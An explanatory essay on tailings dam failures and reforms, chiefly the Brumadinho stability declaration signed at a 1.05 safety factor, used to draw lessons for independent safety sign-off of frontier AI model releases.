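# Tailings dam safety reform and independent safety sign-off for frontier AI models

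## Tailings dams, frontier models and the idea of a safety sign-off

A tailings dam is an embankment that holds mine waste. Between 2014 and 2019, three tailings dams collapsed in Canada and Brazil, killing people in two cases. The mining industry and several governments then changed the rules on who is accountable for a dam, who must review it, and how strict the requirements are when many people live below it. The companies that train the most capable AI models now face calls to let outsiders vouch for their models' safety, and under a White House accord of September 2026, six companies are to hire outside auditors. Mining has a much longer record of outsiders vouching for safety. Some of that record is discouraging, which makes it more useful as a guide to what a credible safety statement about an AI model would need.

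### How a tailings dam goes up

Tailings are the finely ground rock, water and process chemicals left after a mill extracts metal from ore. Mines usually pump them as a slurry into a basin behind a dam. *Towards Zero Harm* (Oberle, Brereton and Mihaylova, 2020), a collection of papers on tailings safety, estimates that mines worldwide produced more than 8 billion tonnes of tailings in 2016, nearly half of it from copper mines. As ore grades fall, each tonne of metal leaves more waste. The collection also estimates that there are about 8,500 tailings sites worldwide, some 3,250 of them active, though nobody has an exact count.

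Mines could store this material behind the kind of dam that holds drinking water, which goes up to full height before the reservoir fills. They mostly don't, because of the cost, as the WISE Uranium Project, an information service on mine waste, points out. The operator (the mining company that controls the dam) builds a low starter dam instead and raises it in stages as the basin fills. The Global Tailings Review's *About Tailings* describes three ways of doing so:

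- In upstream construction, each new wall stands partly on tailings that the mine has already deposited and left to drain. The crest moves inward, over the waste.
- In downstream construction, each new wall rests on the outer slope of the last one, and the crest moves outward, away from the waste.
- In centreline construction, the wall goes straight up and the crest stays where it was.

Upstream raising needs the least fill, but it makes the tailings part of the dam's foundation. It therefore suits dry places with few earthquakes, and the operator has to raise the wall slowly enough for the tailings to dry and consolidate. About 37 per cent of the dams in the largest company survey are of this type. They have more reported past stability problems than most other types, and according to Oberle and colleagues, differences in age, size or earthquake hazard do not explain the gap. Barker, Mojami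 and colleagues, who are dam engineers, attribute every major case of static liquefaction (a collapse that needs no earthquake) to upstream raising.

Staged construction also means that a tailings dam is unfinished for most of its working life. The Brumadinho dam was built in ten raises over 37 years. Anyone who declares such a dam safe is describing a structure that the next raise will change.

### Factor of safety, and failure without warning

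Engineers express the margin of a slope as a factor of safety: the strength available to resist a slide divided by the load driving it. At 1.5 the slope has half as much strength again as it needs. Below 1 it fails. The division is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the strength. Loose tailings hold together mainly through friction between grains, and friction depends on how hard the grains press on each other. Water in the gaps carries part of the weight and relieves that pressure. At any one point in the slope, roughly,

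F = (σ − u) × tan φ / τ

where σ is the weight of material overhead per unit of area, u is the water pressure, φ is the friction angle of the grains and τ is the shear stress pushing the slope outward. Take some invented figures: σ of 500 kilopascals, u of 200, tan φ of 0.6 and τ of 120. The strength is 180 and F is 1.5. If the water pressure rises to 300, F is exactly 1. At 400 it is 0.5. The dam is no heavier and no steeper than before.

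*Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019), the inquiry into the Brumadinho collapse, explains how liquefaction happens. Loose grains that start to slide past each other tend to pack more tightly. If water fills the gaps and has no time to escape, the weight shifts from the grains to the water, the water pressure jumps, and the grains more or less float. A whole dam can fail this way only if it has enough loose, saturated material, a shear stress that is high compared with the strength left after liquefaction, and a trigger.

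The same dam can therefore have two very different factors of safety on the same day. An engineer who assumes that water has time to drain gets a factor comfortably above 1, while one who uses the liquefied strength may get a factor below 1. The conventional slope calculation also leaves out the drop in strength as the material deforms, so Robertson and colleagues used computer models that include it. *Tailings Dam Safety* (2022), from ICOLD, the international commission of dam engineers, links many of the notable recent failures to an apparent lack of understanding of basic soil mechanics. This means an engineer can sign off on a dam honestly but rely on the wrong calculation.

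The Brumadinho dam collapsed without the bulging or cracking that most slopes show before they fail. Its tailings were rich in iron, and the panel concluded that iron oxide had bonded the grains into a stiff, brittle material. The operator had survey markers, ground radar, inclinometers and water-pressure gauges on the dam, but none of them detected a precursor. Drone video from a week before the collapse showed no sign of distress. Satellite images, which the panel analysed afterwards, showed the face sinking by less than 36 millimetres a year, about what slow settlement would produce. The nearest thing to a warning was a faint vibration recorded by a nearby seismograph 28 seconds before the first visible movement. The slope then collapsed in under 10 seconds, and three quarters of the stored material ran out within five minutes.

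The collapse also had no obvious trigger. The mine had stopped adding tailings in July 2016. The panel ruled out earthquakes, blasting and the drilling in progress that day, and attributed the collapse to slow internal creep combined with a small loss of strength after heavy rain. Lawyers for the mine's owner, Vale, had retained the panel, which is a reason to treat its account of the causes with some care, but the speed of the collapse was recorded on video.

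Much of geotechnical practice follows the "observational method", in which engineers build, measure, and keep a remedy prepared for each bad reading. Under the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020), developed in response to the Brumadinho disaster, operators rely on this method only for failures that are not brittle. For brittle failures they must use conservative design criteria, whatever the trigger might be. A statement that a brittle dam is safe therefore depends on someone judging in advance that the margin is wide enough, because by the time an instrument shows a problem it may be too late to act.

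### Three collapses and a standard

- 4 August 2014: the dam at the Mount Polley mine in British Columbia, Canada, failed because the soil beneath it was too weak. Nobody died.
- 5 November 2015: the Fundão dam in Brazil, which belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of Vale and BHP Billiton, failed in what Morgenstern, Vick and colleagues (2016), in *Report on the Immediate Causes of the Failure of the Fundão Dam*, identified as a liquefaction flowslide. It killed 19 people and destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues, CIM Magazine reported.
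- 25 January 2019: the dam at Vale's Córrego do Feijão mine, near Brumadinho in Brazil, collapsed onto the mine's own canteen and offices and the farms and houses beyond. Mining Weekly gives 270 deaths and UNDRR, the UN office for disaster risk, gives 272.
- 5 August 2020: the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management (from here on, the Standard) came out.

After Mount Polley, companies around the world checked their own dams for the same foundation weakness, but the next two dams on the list failed by liquefaction. Oberle and colleagues argue that searching for the flaw behind the last failure can help a little, but draws attention away from how companies and regulators run dams, which had gone wrong somewhere in every documented case.

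Three bodies convened the process to write the Standard in March 2019, two months after Brumadinho: the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM, an association of large mining companies) and the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI, a UN-backed network of investors). Each had an equal say. They chose Bruno Oberle, a former head of the Swiss environment office, as chair because he was not close to industry, government or campaigners, and they accepted that he would therefore know less about mining. A panel of seven experts drafted the Standard. An outside advisory group rejected the first draft outright, and the three conveners negotiated the last disagreements among themselves. Oberle and colleagues concede that the industry was best placed to comment on technical detail, and that outsiders might see the process as an industry policing itself.

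The Standard has 77 auditable requirements but no detailed technical design criteria, and it bans no construction method, including upstream raising. It is also voluntary. ICMM made it a condition of membership, but its members made up only about a third of the global industry, according to UNEP's launch press release, *New Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management aims to improve the safety* (2020). The day after the launch, campaign groups objected that the Standard was "mostly voluntary and mostly management-based", as CIM Magazine's *Global Tailings Review launches new tailings management standard* reports.

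John Howchin, one of the two PRI representatives, said at the launch that the expert panel had assured investors the standard would have prevented Brumadinho. The compendium says more cautiously that many past failures might not have happened, or might have done less harm, and it calls this observation speculative. The cautious version is easier to defend, because a rule about brittle failure helps only if somebody recognises that the dam is brittle and is willing to say so.

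### How a model comes to be released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the best. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, normally decides for itself when the model is ready.

Large developers follow broadly similar processes for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The company publishes a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. One typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Before a release, staff test the model against these thresholds and try hard to draw out the dangerous ability, since a weak test will understate it. If the model crosses a threshold,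 or staff cannot rule out that it has, the policy calls for measures such as filters on dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. An internal group reviews the results, senior executives decide, and the company usually publishes a report alongside the model. The same company therefore sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and makes the decision, and it can also change the policy.

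Outside evaluators can assess a model before and after release. Before release, a developer may give a specialist organisation or a government institute access to a near-final version. The evaluators look for dangerous abilities, try to get past the safeguards, check for behaviour such as deception, and report back to the developer. After release, they can study incidents and, like anyone else, test the public product. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessment still relies on public information and products. Deeper access usually comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what gets published.

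### The parts of a sign-off

A sign-off is a statement that a dam or an AI model meets a stated safety criterion, signed by an identified person or firm and relied on by others. A full description of a sign-off specifies who signs it, which dam or model it covers, which criterion it applies, what evidence supports it, how long it remains valid, and what happens if the signer refuses.

In a safety sign-off for a frontier model, a named firm might state that version 3 of the model, running behind a particular set of filters, does not give a person with an ordinary biology degree substantial help in making a pathogen. The firm would list the tests behind its conclusion. The statement would lapse after six months or at any change to the model or the filters, and the developer would not release the model without it. If the statement didn't specify the version, the developer could apply it to a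 successor that nobody had tested. The developer could also ignore the firm's opinion, even a good one, if release didn't depend on it.

The closest equivalent in the Standard is the dam safety review, a periodic examination that ends in a statement on whether the dam is safe. Here it is beside the usual outside assessment of a model:

| Part | Dam safety review under the Standard | Outside assessment of a frontier model |
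|---|---|---|
| Who | An independent contractor, who may not do two reviews of the same dam in a row | A specialist organisation or government institute, by agreement with the developer if it needs private access |
| Object | One tailings facility, including its operation and governance | Usually one version of a model, sometimes with its safeguards |
| Criterion | Works as intended in normal and unusual conditions, poses no unacceptable risk, meets the applicable safety criteria | Often the developer's own thresholds, or none |
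| Evidence | Technical, operational and governance aspects of the dam | Test results, plus whatever else the developer shares |
| How long | Until the next review, within 5 years for dams that could do the most harm and 10 for the rest | Rarely stated |
| If the answer is no | The operator publishes a summary of material findings | The developer decides |

Dams and AI models differ most in how long a safety finding stays valid. A dam changes with each raise and each wet season, whereas Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their conditions explicitly and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The safeguards in the table's last row are weak for both dams and AI models. The Standard doesn't require an operator to stop using a dam after a bad review. Brazilian law goes further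 by requiring a signed stability declaration, but the Brumadinho dam had one when it collapsed.

People often use "sign-off" loosely for things that lack some of these parts. A test produces a result, such as a water-pressure reading or a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. Advice includes a judgement, but the client is free to reject it, and much of what AI evaluators now produce is closer to advice than to sign-off. A licence is permission from a public authority, which may require a sign-off first and may still refuse permission for reasons unrelated to safety.

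How much a sign-off should be trusted depends on how often the reviewer would refuse when refusal is right. Suppose one dam in twenty falls short of the criterion, and a reviewer signs for every sound dam and half of the unsound ones. The signature lowers the chance that a given dam is unsound from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If the reviewer signs for only one unsound dam in twenty, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. If the reviewer signs for all of them, it stays at 5 per cent and the signature adds no information. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for dams, let alone for models, but they show why it matters what leads reviewers to approve unsound dams. A reviewer may do so out of ignorance, for example by using the wrong material strength, or out of dependence, because they cannot afford to lose the client.

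The mining reforms can be read as attempts to lower that rate. They assign a named engineer to each dam, have a board of outside experts oversee the most dangerous ones, and make the rules stricter where a failure would do more harm. Some of these features were already in use, in one form or another, at dams that failed, so it is an open question which of them would make a signed statement about a frontier model believable.

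## What a signed stability declaration said at Brumadinho

The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, signed the stability declaration that was in force when the Brumadinho dam collapsed. It did so in September 2018, four months before the collapse, and had signed another declaration that June. For both, its engineers calculated a factor of safety of 1.09 against liquefaction. Engineers normally want at least 1.3, but the firm adopted a minimum of 1.05 and declared the dam stable. The dispute about the sign-off is therefore mostly about that minimum, and much less about the measurements.

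### What the declaration certified

Ordinance 70.389 of May 2017, part of Brazil's regulatory overhaul after the Fundão collapse, requires a dam's operator to declare to the national mining agency whether the dam is stable. The *Relatório Final* by a commission at Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União, describes the procedure and recommends sanctions against two TÜV SÜD companies. The operator and an outside auditor both sign the declaration, which is either positive or negative, and file it online. At Brumadinho, the declaration of 13 June 2018 followed an in-depth review required every three years, and the one of 26 September followed a regular inspection. The agency uses the declarations, among other things, to decide which dams to inspect first, so a positive one makes an early inspection less likely.

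The form does not allow a qualified answer. Maria Regina Moretti, an engineer who had worked on the dam for the consultancy Potamos, told the congressional inquiry behind the Câmara dos Deputados' *Relatório final para discussão e votação* that auditors could once attach conditions to a declaration but no longer can. Any doubts go into the accompanying report.

Brazil's technical norm required a safety factor of at least 1.5 for the "drained" case, where water has time to escape, and TÜV SÜD found 1.60. For the "undrained" case, which includes liquefaction, the norm set no minimum and left the designer or auditor to choose one.

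### Eight results for one dam

Between 2016 and 2018 Vale had four firms calculate the undrained factor. The Câmara dos Deputados inquiry collected their results:

| Date | Firm | Undrained factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Geoconsultoria | 1.0 (lowest value, one cross-section) |
| August 2016 | Geoconsultoria | 1.3 |
| March 2017 | Geoconsultoria | 1.3 |
| September 2017 | Tractebel | 1.3 |
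| November 2017 | Potamos | 1.06 |
| March 2018 | Tractebel | 1.3 |
| March 2018 | TÜV SÜD | 1.09 |
| September 2018 | TÜV SÜD | 1.09 |

In March 2018, two firms gave different answers for the same dam, and both reports went to the mining agency. The difference came largely from the strength data. Potamos and TÜV SÜD used only field tests, in which a crew pushes an instrumented cone into the tailings. Tractebel also used laboratory tests. The laboratory samples had not survived intact, and technicians had remoulded them, which made them much stronger than the tailings in the dam.

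Two days after the collapse, Vale's board set up an investigation committee, known as CIAEA, led by the retired Supreme Court justice Ellen Gracie (Vale, 2020). Jasi, in *Vale knew Brazil dam was unstable more than a decade before collapse*, reports from the committee's summary that Geoconsultoria's first results in 2016 were unfavourable, and that it then reached a satisfactory safety factor with a method the committee called "questionable". The method its own subcontractor recommended would have indicated imminent failure. Geoconsultoria was also auditing its own work, because it had designed the dam's last two raises.

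Robertson and colleagues concluded that the dam was only marginally stable and close to failure in undrained conditions. The low figures, including TÜV SÜD's, were therefore among the more accurate ones, and the firm's engineers knew roughly how weak the dam was. Even the Controladoria-Geral da União commission accepts that the firm used more conservative inputs than its predecessors.

### What happened to the firm that reported 1.06

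Potamos, which was not the dam's auditor, was working in a consortium with TÜV SÜD to estimate the monetary risk of a possible collapse. In November 2017 it presented its safety factor of 1.06 to a panel of Brazilian and foreign experts engaged by Vale, and pointed out that good practice called for 1.3. Two of the foreign experts praised the work and agreed that the available data did not justify a figure above 1.06.

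Fernando Alves Lima, who worked for Potamos, described what followed in police testimony that the Câmara dos Deputados inquiry reproduces. A partner at Potamos had suggested asking the regulator for more time to run new tests. In early 2018 Vale asked Potamos for a proposal to run such tests, then asked about doing fewer. Potamos refused, and Vale did not approve the proposal. In March Vale called another meeting, where a different expert suggested another way to interpret the existing data. Potamos disagreed with it. A Vale employee then circulated minutes that, in Potamos's view, misrepresented what Potamos had agreed to. The partner wrote back to correct them and copied in several levels of Vale's management.

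According to Lima, a Vale manager then ordered a list of all of Potamos's contracts with the company so that work on them could stop. At a meeting some days later, she said she had given the order in the heat of the moment and that Vale and Potamos needed each other. Vale then had Potamos hand over its data on the dam to TÜV SÜD, which continued alone. By then, new water-level readings had moved Potamos's result to 1.09, the same figure TÜV SÜD put in its report.

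This account comes from Potamos, which lost work. TÜV SÜD maintains that the consortium ended because it had finished its task, and that Vale found Potamos's next proposal too expensive. Both firms agree that Potamos left after insisting on a safety factor of 1.3, and that TÜV SÜD stayed and then adopted 1.05.

Accounts differ on when Vale replaced Tractebel, which had supported a positive declaration in March 2018 based on its figure of 1.3. The Controladoria-Geral da União commission says Vale replaced it with TÜV SÜD for the June declaration, and treats that decision as evidence of fraud. Public Eye's *Vale and the Brumadinho dam collapse*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, gives a later date: Vale hired Tractebel for the September declaration, Tractebel's inspectors refused to approve the dam, and Vale went back to TÜV SÜD, which signed the declaration. TÜV SÜD calls the change of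 auditor normal commercial practice.

### How 1.09 became a pass

On 13 May 2018 Makoto Namba, an engineer at TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary, wrote to colleagues that the dam would probably not pass. He wrote that the safety factor for its highest section would fall below the required 1.3, so strictly speaking the firm could not sign the stability declaration, and all activity at the mine would have to stop immediately. Vale had promised to lower the water level and to dig out and reprocess the tailings, but this would take two or three years. Namba expected Vale to push the firm "against the wall" at a meeting the next day and ask whether it would sign, and the firm signed the declaration a month later.

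TÜV SÜD gave its justification in the audit it submitted in August 2018. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam* (Emerman, 2019) translates the key sentence, which cites an article by the engineers Leshchinsky and Ambauen and concludes that a safety factor above 1.05 "covers a possible error involved in the calculation method used". The dam's factor was 1.09, so TÜV SÜD called it stable against liquefaction "when considering average values" for the strength of the tailings.

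In numbers, let the load driving the slope be 100. The engineers estimated the strength at 109.

| Minimum factor | Where it came from | Strength required | Result for 109 | Overestimate of strength that a dam at the minimum can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Operating manual and environmental licence | 150 | Fails by 41 | 33% |
| 1.3 | Customary undrained minimum | 130 | Fails by 21 | 23% |
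| 1.05 | TÜV SÜD's audit | 105 | Passes by 4 | 5% |

The Câmara dos Deputados inquiry applies the minimum factor of safety of 1.5 to the undrained case as well, though many engineers would accept 1.3 there. The dam's 1.09 was below both.

The last column matters most. A safety margin exists because engineers do not know the strength exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that their estimates are typically off by 15 per cent in either direction. A dam with a calculated factor of safety of 1.3 then has about a 6 per cent chance of being too weak to hold in undrained conditions. The chance rises to about 29 per cent at 1.09 and 38 per cent at 1.05. Something must still set off the failure, so a dam with such a low factor can stand for years.

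TÜV SÜD's 5 per cent margin covered only calculation error. Moretti, who read the article after the collapse, told the police that it compares two methods of calculating slope stability and sets no minimum factor of safety. The investigation committee agreed, finding that the article "is in reality not intended to establish minimum factors of safety" (quoted in Müller-Hoff, 2020, *Was the Brumadinho dam failure caused by a "normalisation of deviance"?*). Jasi reports that the committee called the criterion "at least inappropriate from a technical standpoint".

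Emerman makes the same objection on engineering grounds, arguing that the real uncertainty was in the properties of the tailings and that the audit had found the data on the dam unreliable. Some water-pressure gauges gave water levels above the surface of the ground. None of the inclinometers, which measure movement inside the dam, had been installed correctly. Geoconsultoria had argued in 2016 that geotechnical engineers cannot know a factor of safety to two decimal places. Rounded to one place, the dam's 1.09 is 1.1, and the 0.04 by which it passed is too small to be meaningful.

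One piece of testimony suggests that the minimum of 1.05 was chosen first and justified afterwards. The Potamos partner told the federal police that he had searched for a precedent for 1.05, found none anywhere in the world, and telephoned Namba. He said Namba answered that he had to reduce the minimum because otherwise the dam would not pass. This is one man's account of a phone call, but the Controladoria-Geral da União commission notes that TÜV SÜD's defence did not name any other project, regulator or engineering body that used 1.05.

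The firm's best argument is that the norm left the choice of minimum to the auditor. The commission concedes this but answers that the auditor's discretion operates within good engineering practice, and that Vale and TÜV SÜD had both previously treated 1.3 as the minimum. Vale's international expert panel also recommended 1.3. A Vale employee emailed that recommendation to others on 10 July 2018, between the two declarations, so it would have been hard for anyone involved to think the question was still open by September.

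The dam's water-level limits had also changed. In late 2017 two water-pressure gauges were at the "attention" level. In January 2018 Geoconsultoria issued a revised chart under the old document number. The new chart raised the water level considered normal by about 2 metres for one gauge and by more than 5 metres for the other. The Câmara dos Deputados inquiry points out that this allowed a higher water level in the section that the auditors considered most sensitive.

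### The other contracts

TÜV SÜD was selling Vale other services while it audited the dam. According to Müller-Hoff, the investigation committee found that the firm had accepted a "considerably larger consultancy contract" from Vale around the time of the audit. The committee warned that such arrangements could lead auditors to compromise their judgement to stay on good terms with the company. Jasi adds that one design contract was dated the day after a meeting at which Vale reportedly pressed TÜV SÜD to certify the dam. The Vale group that supervised the auditors also hired their firms for other work.

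In one email, which the Controladoria-Geral da União commission cites, the firm's employees wrote that Vale was using another of the firm's contracts as "blackmail". In another, an employee asked what would happen to the credibility of the results, and whether Vale would bring in a new company each time a dam failed until it got the answer it wanted. *Dammbruch von Brumadinho*, a factsheet from the German human rights organisation ECCHR, describes internal emails that suggest employees feared losing Vale's business if the firm refused.

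TÜV SÜD replies that the emails record ordinary technical discussion, that its departments were independent of each other, that it earned only market-rate fees, and that it signed the design contract before either declaration. The last point does not help it much, because the client can cancel a signed contract, as nearly happened to Potamos, and that risk can influence an auditor as much as the prospect of a new contract. Even Vale's former head of iron ore told a Senate inquiry that TÜV SÜD's double role could be a conflict of interest.

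### From the signature to the collapse

On 11 June 2018, while a crew was installing a drain in the dam, water broke through part of the embankment and carried fine material out of the slope. The leak took three days to control. TÜV SÜD's engineer signed the declaration on 12 June and Vale's manager signed on 13 June, the day before he joined an inspection of the damage. Neither company reported the incident to the mining agency. TÜV SÜD says it did not affect the dam's stability, but the Controladoria-Geral da União commission says the agency should have had the chance to judge that for itself. The water flow readings behind the declaration were also old, ending in September 2017.

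TÜV SÜD made 17 safety recommendations along with its declaration, and by its own account Vale ignored many of them. The August audit found broken drainage channels, internal drains damaged by cows and siphons fitted upside down. According to Emerman, earlier audits had listed these defects and nobody had fixed them. Moretti testified that a drainage channel in need of repair is no reason to withhold a declaration, but a factor of safety below the accepted criteria is, because nobody can rule out every possible trigger. The commission goes further and argues that an auditor who has 17 recommendations and no power to enforce them should refuse to sign until the client has carried them out. Once Vale had its positive declaration, it had little reason to spend money on the recommendations.

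Vale also left its offices and canteen below the dam. Jasi reports that the company's own emergency studies had found that the tailings would reach the administrative buildings in about a minute, yet it never discussed concrete plans to move the buildings. The dam gave way at 12:28, when many miners were at lunch, and released 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings. The death toll is given as 270, or as 272 when it includes the unborn children of two pregnant women who died.

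Investigators still disagree about what triggered the collapse. Robertson and colleagues blamed creep and ruled out drilling. Por Dentro de Minas reported that later simulations found no relevant role for creep and suggested some additional event. Federal police experts named drilling as the trigger but, according to Brasil de Fato, added that it would not have brought down a dam of acceptable stability. Whether drilling was the trigger matters for judging the declaration, because TÜV SÜD had warned Vale against it.

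### What TÜV SÜD says in its defence

In a public statement, TÜV SÜD said the declaration described the dam's condition at the time it went to Vale. The company added that it had told Vale in the accompanying report what to avoid, including drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. The firm denies any legal liability for the collapse, and its chief executive said in 2019 that an internal review had cleared it. Criminal hearings in Brazil and civil claims in Munich continue.

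The timing argument would be a good one if the dam had been sound in September and had deteriorated by January. TÜV SÜD claims that the dam deformed progressively after the audit. But the firm had the safety factor of 1.09 before it signed, and the charge against it concerns what it knew then. The warnings are an even weaker defence. A dam that is safe only if nobody drills into it or blasts nearby is conditionally safe, and the declaration had no place for conditions.

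TÜV SÜD also argues that a refusal would have saved nobody. It reads the ordinance as requiring the dam's closure and extra safety measures after a negative declaration, but not the evacuation of people downstream, and says no remedy could have worked in time. The Controladoria-Geral da União commission deliberately does not address causation. Namba's email gives a reason to doubt the firm's argument, because he thought a refusal would stop all work at the mine. Most of the dead were Vale's workers, so if he was right and the stoppage had lasted until January, far fewer people would have been in the canteen.

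### The same steps in a model release

The sign-off failed in a series of steps, and each step has a counterpart in the release of an AI model when the developer sets its own safety threshold.

The problem at Brumadinho began with a signer who could choose the criterion. Suppose an AI developer believes that a model becomes dangerous if it scores 30 on a test of help with biological weapons. Its policy calls for stronger safeguards at 20, because testers may fail to draw out everything the model can do. A new model scores 27. Staff then move the threshold to 28, arguing that scores vary by only two points between runs. The model now passes, though the evidence hasn't changed. The new margin covers variation between runs, which is the smallest source of error, but ignores the largest, which is that testers may miss some of what the model can do. The 1.05 factor of safety had the same flaw.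 Such a change would be harder to challenge in AI. Engineers recognised 1.05 as strange because they had used 1.3 for years, whereas there may be nothing to compare a model's threshold with except the developer's previous policy. If the developer publishes its policies with dates, outsiders can at least see that the number has changed.

The signer also depended on the client. That dependence can create pressure without any threat, and Namba was already worrying about the meeting with Vale the day before it took place. An outside evaluator of AI models may similarly depend on a developer for fees and early access to the next model. If it also sells the developer help with building safeguards, it could lose that contract too. When the developer's own employees make the judgement, they depend on the developer for their jobs.

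Vale could replace a firm that gave an answer it did not want. An AI developer could also commission a second evaluation with a narrower scope, or give the work to a team that interprets the same results more favourably. This might be easier for the developer than it was for Vale, which was legally required to find an outside firm willing to sign. Where no rule requires an outside opinion, a developer that dislikes the one it gets can proceed without one. If the first evaluator's contract forbids disclosure, the public will not learn that the evaluator refused to sign off.

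Finally, a single positive answer hid all the doubt. The safety factor of 1.09 rested on average strengths and faulty gauges, but people further from the dam heard that it was "stable". Vale's board received mostly positive reports, which emphasised that the dams had stability declarations. The equivalent in a model release is a sentence saying that the model does not reach the threshold. The testers may have had only a week, worked on an earlier version or disagreed about the result, and senior executives may see none of that. If the developer leaves out the score and the margin, a reader cannot tell whether the model scored 5 or 27.

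## The engineer of record: one named person who answers for the dam

At Brumadinho, TÜV SÜD was the outside auditor of a dam that others had designed, and Vale could replace the firm between declarations. An engineer of record stays with a dam much longer. This firm or engineer answers for the design and checks, year after year, that the dam performs as designed.

The role of engineer of record comes from ordinary construction. *Engineer of Record Services for Tailings Facilities* (Ridlen, Kerr and Morgan, 2021) traces it to North America in the early twentieth century and says it drew wide attention after the Hyatt Regency disaster of 1981, when two hotel walkways in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. Someone had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, and nobody had recalculated the strength. According to the paper, the role is harder at a tailings dam, largely because construction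 goes on for as long as the mine does.

### What the role involves

Under the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*, the operator hires an engineering firm with experience of comparable dams. The firm nominates a senior engineer to represent it, and the operator must approve that person and verify that he or she has the experience, skills and time for the work. Alternatively, the operator can appoint one of its own employees, who may leave the design to an outside firm but must know it thoroughly. The engineer of record has five main duties:

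- Write a design basis report, which sets out the assumptions, criteria and operating limits behind the design, and update it whenever one of them changes materially.
- Sign a record of what the mine actually built after each material change, together with the site's own tailings engineer.
- Review the monitoring data and approve the monitoring reports.
- Review the dam's construction and performance at least once a year, unless a senior independent reviewer does so.
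- Prepare a periodic Deviance Accountability Report, which adds up the effects of all the changes made to the dam.

The Standard also requires a written agreement that describes the engineer's authority and the operator's obligations to the engineer. The accountable executive chooses the engineer, and that choice is "informed, but not decided, by procurement personnel", since a purchasing department has a reason to prefer the cheapest bid. If the engineer changes, the operator needs a detailed plan for passing on the data and the knowledge of how the dam was built.

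Three other roles are easy to confuse with this one:

| Role | Employer | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable executive | The operator; reports directly to the chief executive | The safety of the company's dams, including the choice of engineer of record |
| Responsible tailings facility engineer | The operator | Managing one dam from day to day, including its budget |
| Engineer of record | An outside firm or the operator | The design, and whether the dam performs as designed |
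| Dam safety reviewer | An outside contractor | An opinion on the dam at one point in time |

The engineer of record need not be independent. Dam safety reviewers and members of review boards must certify in writing that they follow best practice in avoiding conflicts of interest, but the Standard does not require this of the engineer of record, who may be an employee of the operator. An engineer from an outside firm often judges that firm's own design. This was a defect in Geoconsultoria's audit at Brumadinho, because an audit is supposed to be a second opinion. An engineer of record gives the first opinion, which is valuable because it draws on long and close knowledge of the dam. The review boards still have to check it.

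The Standard also leaves some doubt about who holds the role. Its glossary defines the engineer of record as a firm, but a named engineer represents that firm. Mount Polley showed how dangerous it can be when the engineer and the firm have different ideas about who holds the role.

### Adding up small changes

Mine operators constantly change their dams, usually for reasons that seem sensible at the time. For example, a crew may build the slope a little steeper because rock is short that year, or a broken pipe may leave the pond against the dam for a season. Engineers can approve each change on its merits without considering the combined effect of all of them. The Deviance Accountability Report requires the engineer of record to assess how the changes together affect risk and to recommend remedies. The accountable executive must approve the report.

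Take an invented dam with a factor of safety of 1.5 and a required minimum of 1.3. Four changes each reduce the factor by a small percentage:

| Change | Reduction | Factor if this were the only change | Factor after all changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper outer slope, "for one season" | 10% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Supporting berm built too low | 6% | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| Pond standing against the dam | 5% | 1.43 | 1.21 |
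| Extra metre of height | 4% | 1.44 | 1.16 |

An engineer who compares each change separately with the original design approves all four, while one who keeps a running total of their effects stops at the second. Real effects don't simply multiply, because a steep slope may matter more when the pond is high, which is another reason for one person to assess the changes together.

López, Faundes and colleagues (2026), in *DAR as a Pillar of GISTM Governance*, describe such reports for two tailings facilities in the same mining group. They count embankment raises, damage to the plastic liner and periods when the water stood closer to the crest than planned. They link each deviation to the ways the dam could fail, then reassess how likely failure is and how much harm it would do. All four work for Knight Piésold, an engineering firm that sells this kind of service. Their case studies are evidence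 that engineers can produce such a report, but don't establish whether one has ever prevented a failure.

### Mount Polley

Knight Piésold was also the first engineer of record at Mount Polley, from 1995 until early 2011, when the engineering firm AMEC took over. A third firm, BGC, was due to take over after the 2014 construction season, but the dam failed that August.

The provincial government and two First Nations appointed an expert panel to find out why. The Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel's *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015) traces the failure to a layer of clay and silt, left by a glacial lake, beneath one of the three embankments. The layer was fairly stiff before construction, but as the dam grew, its weight brought the clay to a state in which it could fail before water had time to drain from it. The designers did not know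 the layer was there and had assumed that all such soils under the dam were stiff. The embankment above it was almost 40 metres high, with a slope of 1.3 metres across for each metre up. The panel calculated that with the originally planned slope of 2 to 1, the factor of safety would have been 1.28 and the dam would have stood.

In 2006 the mine was short of waste rock, so Knight Piésold's design allowed a steep "interim" slope of 1.4 to 1, which the mine would flatten once that stage was complete. The mine completed the stage in 2007 but didn't flatten the slope, and AMEC later postponed the work until the whole dam was finished. The mine was also still building a buttress on another embankment years after the buttress first appeared in the Stage 4 design. In an earlier stage the mine had left out a rock zone and a berm, and nobody recalculated the stability of the dam as built.

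The engineers had also had some warning about the clay. In 2005 the provincial mines ministry asked about soft material found in a groundwater well near the embankment. Knight Piésold replied that the deposit was discontinuous and would not affect stability. In 2011 AMEC considered the same well and dismissed it because it lay about 140 metres beyond the foot of the dam. The breach occurred 300 metres west of that well.

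While designing Stage 6, Knight Piésold once calculated the dam's stability using the strength that soft clay has when it fails quickly. The factor of safety was 1.1, which the firm took as confirmation that the dam would remain stable. According to the Independent Expert Engineering Investigation and Review Panel, nobody questioned that conclusion again. AMEC continued to use higher strengths in its calculations.

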